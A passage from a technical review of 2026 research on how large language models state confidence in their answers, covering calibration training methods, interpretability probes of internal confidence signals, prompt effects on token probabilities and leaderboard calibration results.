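| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Detection improved for all three models, including on questions they had not trained on. Llama's AUROC on GSM8K, for example, rose from 0.503 to 0.701. But on TruthfulQA it rose only from 0.543 to 0.574, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at chance.

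Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's ratings had a lower ECE than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (0.097 against 0.164) and a higher average AUROC (0.628 against 0.595). Nearly all of the AUROC gain came from StrategyQA, and the average difference on the other four datasets was 0.01. Using a small outside rater therefore mostly improved calibration rather than error detection.

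### Values that a model never tries

In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues argued in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that RLCR and similar methods are hampered by starting with models that rarely state low confidence. They sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidences stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does, so a model that almost never states 20% confidence has little chance to learn that this would have earned a higher reward.

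Wang and colleagues make this precise by treating the choice of a confidence value as a softmax over *K* options. Let *uᵢ* be the average reward for stating value *i*, and *J* the average over all values at their current probabilities. Training adjusts the score η*ᵢ* behind each value in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The factor π*ᵢ* makes the push on a rare value weak, however good that value is. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of problem and states its confidence as either 95% or 60%. Stating 60% earns 0.1225 more on average. If the model states each value half the time, the push towards 60% is 0.031. If it states 95% in 99 cases out of 100, the push is 0.0012, about 25 times weaker. In general, when one value has 99% of the probability, the absolute sizes of all the pushes add up to at most 0.02.

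This bound limits each training step but doesn't determine where training ends. ConfTuner's loss is the same expected squared error, so it has the same gradient on average, yet ConfTuner improved AUROC for all three of its models. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the slow start matters in practice.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods. During training, ECE improved from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC worsened from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Over eight attempts at a question, the model stated an average of about five different confidence values or fewer. After RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on the harder MinervaMath than on MATH-500, another mathematics test, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

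RLCR does better in the final tests than in these training curves. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the training runs discarded questions that the model always or never solved. If the curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest part of error detection, which is telling those two kinds of question apart.

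### Teaching the full scale first

The remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question and gave every reply a target confidence that averages the question's success rate *s* with the reply's own correctness *c*:

$$\text{target} = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,c$$

If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right answers get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The average target is still 30%, so the targets remain calibrated for the question as a whole, but every right answer has a higher target than every wrong one.

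In a smaller test of the targets alone, fine-tuning on an equal mix of success rate and correctness gave an AUROC of 0.797 on mathematics. Using only the success rate gave 0.733, and using only correctness gave 0.681.

Most questions were either always or never solved, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 replies for each of 100 target values. They trained the model to write the target confidence on all of these replies but to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn faulty solutions.

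They tested Qwen3-8B on 16 benchmarks, eight in mathematics and eight in unfamiliar areas such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
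| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Wang and colleagues found that all five reinforcement learning methods they tried had better average ECE and AUROC when training started from CalibSFT. Averaged over the five methods, AUROC rose by 0.066 in mathematics and 0.032 elsewhere. On some tests, however, only calibration improved. With RLCR on HotpotQA, for example, CalibSFT cut the ECE from 0.198 to 0.109 while AUROC stayed at 0.59.

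To measure the practical benefit of the better ranking, Wang and colleagues also looked for the lowest confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers under a set limit, with a 95% statistical guarantee. With a 10% limit in mathematics, a user could accept 31% of answers from RLCR alone and 63% from RLCR after CalibSFT. A perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, even with a 20% limit, a user could accept no answers from RLCR alone and 20% from the combination, compared with 55% under a perfect ranking.

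Some of this gain may come simply from the model making finer distinctions in confidence. After RLCR alone, the three most common confidence values made up 68% of the model's mathematics replies, which left few useful thresholds. After CalibSFT and RLCR, they made up 21%. Collecting the replies took the most compute, about 147 GPU-hours, slightly more than the RLCR run itself.

### A preregistered failure

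An experiment with a smaller model failed because its training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that ten sampled answers would support. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer with close to maximum confidence, and its AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%.

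Following the plan registered before collecting the data, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. That filter removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low targets. The model learned to report 95% confidence regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that required stopping under the plan's rules.

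Cacioli then ran an unplanned version without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control that shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned something about which answers were wrong, not just a new format. But almost all its stated confidences were now either 5% or 95%. Answers given 95% were right 77% of the time and those given 5% were right 22% of the time, so the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were far too extreme. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. These results come from one run of one model and need repeating.

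Cacioli compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with the 0.999 obtained by counting how many of the ten samples are correct. The comparison is unfair to the trained model because counting correct samples, unlike ordinary self-consistency, requires the answer key.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

CalibSFT combines a question's difficulty and an answer's correctness in one number, while *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state two separate numbers. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, the model states its confidence in that answer, and training compares this with whether the answer was right.

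Finlay and colleagues had to train the early estimate on its own first, because when they trained everything together from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. This is much as one would expect from Wang and colleagues' argument, but Finlay and colleagues instead attribute it to the success rate being the same for every attempt at a problem, which produces a weaker training signal than the rewards that vary between attempts.

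They compared methods by training two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for the confidence stated after answering. The middle row shows a simplified version of an earlier method, in which the model states its confidence only after answering but is trained to do so using the question's success rate.

| | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 30B | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 30B |
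|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.144 / 0.808 |
| One number, success rate | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.121 / 0.840 | 0.183 / 0.868 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.111 / 0.857 |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE in every column but the highest AUROC in only one. The mathematics scores are probably slightly too favourable for all the methods, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose the best version of each model.

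On TriviaQA, training on the success rate detected errors best, even though that target is identical for right and wrong answers to the same question. This makes sense if detecting trivia errors depends mostly on recognising which questions the model tends to fail. The 7B model's second number also added only modest information about the specific answer. On the unfamiliar datasets, it averaged 5 points above the first number for right answers and 3.6 points below it for wrong ones.

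### Better detection or only better calibration

A squared penalty rewards an overconfident model much more for lowering all its stated confidences than for giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. After correctness-only training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.37. Stating its accuracy, 63%, as its confidence every time would have cut that to 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. RLCR reached 0.21, so a model could have achieved most of that improvement without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

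Some methods produced confidence scores with low calibration error that barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues started from the model trained on correctness and applied the penalty only to the text after its answer. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. In Finlay and colleagues' comparison, a 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 in mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508.

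RLCR and ConfTuner improved detection on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and CalibSFT added to RLCR's gains. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT improved detection in mathematics and worsened it elsewhere, although calibration improved in both cases. CALIBER's consistent advantage over the other trained methods is in calibration. Cacioli's unfiltered run greatly improved detection but produced badly calibrated confidence scores, which a user could correct afterwards with a batch of graded answers.

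## 2026: what the stated number depends on

When a model writes "95%", the number may come from an internal assessment of its answer or from imitating the text it was trained on. People who state their confidence often choose 80%, 90% or 95%, and the model may do the same whatever the question. Xiong and colleagues suspected imitation in 2023, partly because the values they collected resembled patterns in such text.

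The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model contains a good estimate of whether its answers are correct but reports it badly, a better prompt or the kind of training that Wang and colleagues proposed can bring the stated number closer to that estimate. A better prompt cannot do this if the estimate doesn't exist. Several studies in 2026 looked for such an estimate inside the network.

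### How Gemma arrives at a number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (March 2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the point at which Google's Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence. The model first answered TriviaQA questions in a few words. A new prompt then gave it the question, its own answer, a line break and a list of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model had to pick a class without reasoning. It answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

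A language model's internal state at any token can depend only on that token and the text before it. The line break after Gemma's answer comes before the request for a confidence, so if the model's state there already encodes a confidence, the model computed it without being prompted to. Alternatively, the model may compute its confidence only at the final colon, by attending to the question and answer.

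Gemma represents each token at each of its 62 layers as a long list of numbers, called activations. Kumaran and colleagues altered these activations to see how this affected the stated confidence.

- **Steering.** They averaged the activations at the line break over 25 "Almost certain" questions and subtracted the average over 25 "No chance" questions. Adding this difference while the model processed other questions raised its stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. This worked best in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the equivalent change worked best in layers 30 to 35, which come later in the computation.
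- **Patching.** They replaced the tokens of the answer with an average over other answers, which pushed the stated confidence down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token recovered none.
- **Swapping.** They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the activations carried confidence and not just the content of the answer.
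- **Blocking.** They stopped some tokens from drawing on others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed the digit about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed the digit about 21% of the time.

Together, the experiments suggest that Gemma forms a confidence estimate as it finishes its answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked. The information probably takes other routes too, because each intervention had only a partial effect. With the longer ten-class prompt, cutting the direct link between the colon and the line break changed nothing, apparently because the information also travelled through the instruction tokens.

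Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the stored confidence merely repeats the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Altering the activations just before the answer, where the model generates its first word, had no effect on the stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, and that this evaluation contains more information than the token probabilities.

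The extra 38% is variation in the model's stated confidence, and it could include anything that moves that number, such as a tendency to state high confidence on certain subjects. It therefore doesn't necessarily make the number more accurate. Mean token probability was a slightly better guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The experiments are good evidence that the number comes from an internal state tied to the answer, but they don't show that this state predicts correctness better than token probability does.

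The main result also held for Qwen2.5 7B, for mathematics and MMLU questions, and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral. In Magistral, overwriting the activations at the line break had no effect, probably because the last part of the chain of thought held similar information. Kumaran and colleagues used one wording for each type of prompt, so they don't know whether telling a model to be cautious would change the stored confidence or only the confidence it states.

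### Asking the model to check its answer

If Gemma evaluates its answers, it should be able to reject some of the wrong ones. In April 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*). They then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. Gemma had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.76 and 0.20 for token probability.

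Gemma answered yes for 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so most of its errors went undetected. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Treated as a confidence score with two levels, the verdict has an AUROC of (1 + 0.98 − 0.68)/2 = 0.65, well below that of the stated confidence. A yes-or-no question leaves the threshold to the model, and Gemma's threshold for yes was very low. A user can catch more errors by asking for a number and choosing the threshold. Gemma answered yes less often, and separated right from wrong better, when it checked wrong answers that it hadn't written itself.

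Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.737), while token probability was at chance (0.481). Stated confidence and the decision to accept or reject an answer therefore seem to depend on a common evaluation that token probabilities don't capture.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations at the line break after the answer. Among wrong answers, it predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.892 in one analysis and 0.958 in another. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model holds more information about its own accuracy than it states. These scores only weakly support that conclusion, because the probe was predicting what the model would say rather than whether the answer was right. More direct evidence comes from cases where Gemma replaced a wrong answer. The probe predicted whether the new answer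 would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's confidence and other outputs did no better than chance.

### What forecasting models encode but do not state

A more direct way to look for unreported information is to train a probe to predict correctness and compare its predictions with stated confidence on the same answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) did this with three models that answer questions about future events from news articles in the prompt. One was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting, and the other two were general models from the GLM family.

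| | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the specialised forecaster, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better than stated confidence at picking out wrong forecasts. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and an ordinary correction fitted to graded forecasts could remove much of this overconfidence without access to the network. The probe ranked answers better than stated confidence for both GLM models, but some of their chains of thought already contained the final answer or a probability, which the probe could pick up. When those cases were excluded, the probe still had a clear AUROC advantage of 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, but its advantage for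 GLM-4.7-Flash fell to 0.055, which was too small to rule out chance. Of the three models, therefore, only GLM-4.5-Air clearly encoded information about its errors that its stated confidence lacked.

Sarfati and colleagues also had a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and on 67% of the questions it gave the answer it usually reached by reasoning. Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reasoning improved stated confidence on trivia. The articles may explain the difference, because a model could detect before reasoning whether they contain a promising answer. The 8B forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer and on only 26% to 33% when they didn't.

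The written reasoning also left out influences on the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues removed single articles from the 8B forecaster's prompts, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. A probe still predicted whether the probability rose or fell in 79% of those 107 cases.

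### High numbers whatever the question

The best evidence that the stated number depends on habit comes from small models. Cacioli (2026, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*) asked seven of them 524 TriviaQA questions, with a one-line instruction to answer and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies stated 95% or more, although most of the models got 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

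Cacioli classified all seven models' confidence as invalid, using a screen that splits the scores at 50% and rejects a model if more than 95% of them fall on the same side. That screen is too strict as a test of error detection. Model B in the earlier ten-answer example would fail it because its confidence never went below 85%, despite an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC figures are better evidence, and they show weak detection that varied between models. Averaged over the seven models, confidence was also lower on harder questions (rank correlation 0.50), so the stated numbers depended partly on the question.

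Saturation depends on the prompt as well as the model. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the seven models Cacioli tested, stated a confidence of 95% or more in at least 72% of its replies. With the ten-class prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used, the same model had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65 on TriviaQA. It could hardly have achieved these scores by choosing the top class nearly every time. The ten-class prompt gave it much better calibration, but its error detection was still only modest.

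Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested whether stated confidence falls when questions get harder. Their main comparison covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five datasets and five wordings of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. If nearly all of their calibration error was overconfidence, their average stated confidence was between 85% and 98%.

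On four easier tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the stated numbers were about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, sometimes better and sometimes worse. One would expect this from a model that states roughly 90% for every answer. However, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration rather than ranking, so within their narrow high range the numbers could still be weakly ranked, with right answers tending to score above wrong ones.

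### Between the internal signal and the number

If small models encode how likely they are to be right, some of that information must be lost before they state their confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this loss in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to find the model's success rate, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to estimate its chance of solving the problem, not to solve it.

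Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states. The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and signals along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

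Their interventions are more convincing evidence of the separation. Pushing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. Miao and Ungar also chose the size of the push for each question so that the stated confidence matched a success probe's estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The models therefore held usable information about which problems they could solve that their stated confidence didn't properly reflect. The method needs access to the model's internals and graded answers for training. Miao and Ungar measured calibration but not ranking.

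Miao and Ungar also describe a "reasoning contamination effect". When a prompt asked for a confidence and a solution together, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine of −0.63. When it asked for confidence alone, the cosine was as high as +0.26. The name is misleading, because the prompt asked for the confidence first and the researchers used activations from before the model had written anything, so written reasoning couldn't have caused the reversal.

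Calibration training also seems to change how the model turns its internal signal into a stated number. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training mainly changed late layers, and that most of the errors remaining afterward had low stated confidence. It interprets this as the model expressing more clearly a signal it already had after pretraining.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, used attention and gradients to trace which parts of the text influence the stated number. They found that the number can be largely independent of the answer, which they identify as a cause of overconfidence. This may be compatible with the finding that Gemma's confidence comes from its answer tokens, despite the apparent contradiction. Kim and Kang's experiments with supplied answers, described below, suggest that a model may detect an absurd answer but hardly distinguish between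 plausible ones.

### The same answers with different text before them

In May 2026, Kim and Kang showed how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, whereas many of the comparisons so far treat it as a fixed property of the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model answered with Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt, without reasoning. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different texts.

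Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's *n* tokens, which stops long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{context},\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, scores √0.36 = 0.6. These are the averages over the 20 combinations.

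| Confidence measure | Mean value | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability after the full confidence prompt, with "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

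Whether stated confidence detects errors better than token probability depends on the prompt used to measure token probability. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt that had produced the answers. The full prompt raised token probability's AUROC in all 20 combinations. It changed which signal was better in 13 of them, and in 8 of those 13 the better signal's lead was statistically clear with either prompt.

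The ECEs in the table are nearly equal, but the errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, while after the full prompt it was above accuracy in all 20. The full prompt therefore usually improved calibration when accuracy was above 50%, but never when it was below 50%. A correction fitted to token probabilities in one context also worked badly in the other.

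Most of the gain in AUROC came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised it from 0.549 to 0.722 without asking for a confidence. This instruction probably helped because an assistant answering a bare question often starts with a full sentence, so the probability of the short answer also reflects uncertainty about the wording. Once the rest of the prompt was in place and the reply began with "Guess:", asking for a probability changed the AUROC by only 0.002.

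The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and when the prompt asked for confidence from 0 to 100. It was weaker in base models, where the full prompt improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 combinations. With multiple-choice questions, where the bare prompt already asked for only a letter, the AUROC gap changed by just 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never clearly changed.

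### What this means for claims that one signal is better

A claim that stated confidence beats token probability, or the reverse, is incomplete without the prompt used for each. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons covering 15 methods. The comparisons fully described the text before the scored answer for only 11 of the methods, and the prompt asked for confidence in 5 of those 11.

This may explain part of the disagreement between earlier papers. Ni and colleagues, who favoured token probability, measured it after a prompt that also asked for confidence. Tian and colleagues, who favoured stated confidence, estimated token probability from answers to a prompt that didn't ask for confidence. The two groups also used different models and questions, so the prompt can't account for the whole difference. Each result holds for the method that produced it, but neither shows that one signal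 is better in general.

The natural choice for checking a model's own answers is the token probability from the prompt that produced them. In that setting, its average AUROC was 0.055 higher than the stated number's in Kim and Kang's tests. It was also slightly ahead with Gemma, by 0.02 in one study and 0.04 in the other. The models in all these comparisons answered without reasoning, so the results don't show which signal works better for reasoning models.

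### Answers the model did not write

Kim and Kang also tested what stated confidence depends on by putting an answer they had chosen after "Guess:", without saying who wrote it, and having the model write only the probability. The models gave an answer to a different question 18% on average, so the answer did affect their stated confidence. They were much worse at telling plausible answers apart.

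| Two answers to the same question | Difference in average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +5.6 points |
| Reference answer minus another accepted form of it, where the two differ (TriviaQA) | +15.2 points |
| The model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +4.4 points |
| The model's own wrong answer minus the reference answer | +0.8 points |

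Changing how a correct answer was written affected stated confidence more than replacing it with a wrong one. When Kim and Kang wrote the correct TriviaQA answers in their other accepted form, the wrong answers received about 2 points more confidence. The models themselves used the reference form far more often, so stated confidence may partly measure how familiar an answer looks.

The reference answer received more confidence than the wrong answer in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. If ties count as half, stated confidence was higher for the right answer 55% of the time, whereas its AUROC in the main experiment was 0.702. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs mostly come from questions that the models found hard, but they suggest that much of the error detection comes from recognising difficult questions and little from judging the particular answer.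 This would also explain why Gemma accepted so many of its own mistakes, and it fits Finlay and colleagues' results on trivia.

### Practical measurement choices

The response scale matters less than whether the model can handle the instructions. In the March study, Gemma's AUROC was 0.71 with ten classes, 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 9. But Cacioli's version of the ten-class prompt cut the accuracy of five of the seven small models to below 5%. The system prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but none to answer the question, so the models probably often gave a class and no answer. Reading a few raw replies would reveal this kind of failure.

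Some replies contain no readable confidence. With one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's wordings, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of film reviews and 0.6% of news articles, while with three other wordings the rate was mostly above 80%. An average over wordings would hide that failure. Dropping the unreadable replies can distort the results. In Cacioli's main test, 18.8% of the right answers lacked a readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of the wrong ones, so dropping them made the models look less accurate than they were. A system that uses confidence to flag errors needs a rule for such replies, and the cautious rule is to send them for review.

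Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values for an entire set of film reviews and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. They compared methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, which by convention ends at 100% accuracy once every answer has been rejected. With so many ties, the curve has few points, and its area depends heavily on how the analyst joins them.

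If a model gives every answer the same confidence and is right 70% of the time, the curve has only a starting point at 70% and the conventional end point at 100%. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.85, although the confidence is useless for detecting errors. A step that stays at 70% until the end gives the correct area, 0.70. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared both methods on four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B.

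| | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples fell from first place to last. Steps are the better of the two, but they can be slightly too strict, since a user may also reject part of a tied group at random. Kim and Kang account for this by averaging over all orders of the tied answers.

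Merdjanovska and colleagues also found a way to break most of the ties. When a model writes "95", it assigns some probability to other digits as well. Their method replaces each written digit with the average of all ten digits *d*, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the model gives 70% to "9" and 30% to "8" as the tens digit, and then 80% to "5" and 20% to "0" as the units digit, its probability-weighted average confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. This is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit depend on which tens digit the model actually wrote.

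The weighting raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 on any dataset to at least 630. The area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE stayed the same. The main benefit is therefore a finer choice of threshold. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user had to reject 39.7% of the answers with the written numbers and 28.1% with the weighted ones. The method adds no model calls, but it requires the token probabilities of the digits, which many closed models no longer provide.

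## Do newer models report confidence more reliably? Repeated tests to late 2026

Several tests have put the same questions to successive generations of models. In most, the newer models are better calibrated, but much of the improvement comes from being right more often. Evidence on discrimination is scarcer and more mixed. AUROC has risen in some product lines, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, and barely changed in others. The earlier step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 also improved calibration much more than AUROC.

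### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled it with nearly 1,000 subject experts. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

The prompt asks for a final answer and a confidence estimate, following the method that Wei and colleagues used for SimpleQA. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares the answer with the key. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists each model's accuracy and its root-mean-square calibration error:

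$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This is ECE with the gaps squared before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight.

In late November 2026, the lowest entry was GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 2.72% (Texas A&M (2026) gives 2.7%) and a calibration error of 89 points. The top entry had an accuracy of 54.80% and a calibration error of 39 points, less than half of GPT-4o's. This looks like a big improvement in how models report their confidence.

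### How much of the improvement is accuracy

The RMS error is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so an overconfident model's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its error. That maximum is 92% for GPT-4o and 94% for the top entry, so the two models may have stated about the same confidence on average. A model that stated 92% confidence after every answer would have an error of 89 at GPT-4o's accuracy and 37 at the top entry's accuracy, and 37 is slightly lower than the top entry's actual error.

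GPT-4o's mean confidence must have been above 75%. Its RMS error was 0.89, and no gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 100 points, so the average gap was at least about 0.89², or 79 points. The 75% figure allows for rounding and for the few right answers.

The table shows the same calculation for other entries. The model names come from the May 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article and from a February version.

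| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling on mean confidence | Error if it always stated 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% | 68 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% | 48 |
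| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% | 46 |
| Second entry, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% | 46 |
| Top entry, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% | 37 |

Kimi K2.5 did about as well as a model that always gives 92% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse. The GPT-5 and Claude models had errors 9 to 12 points lower than that constant-confidence baseline, so their stated confidence must have been lower. The second entry's error of 20 requires a mean confidence of 67% or less, which is a real change in stated confidence.

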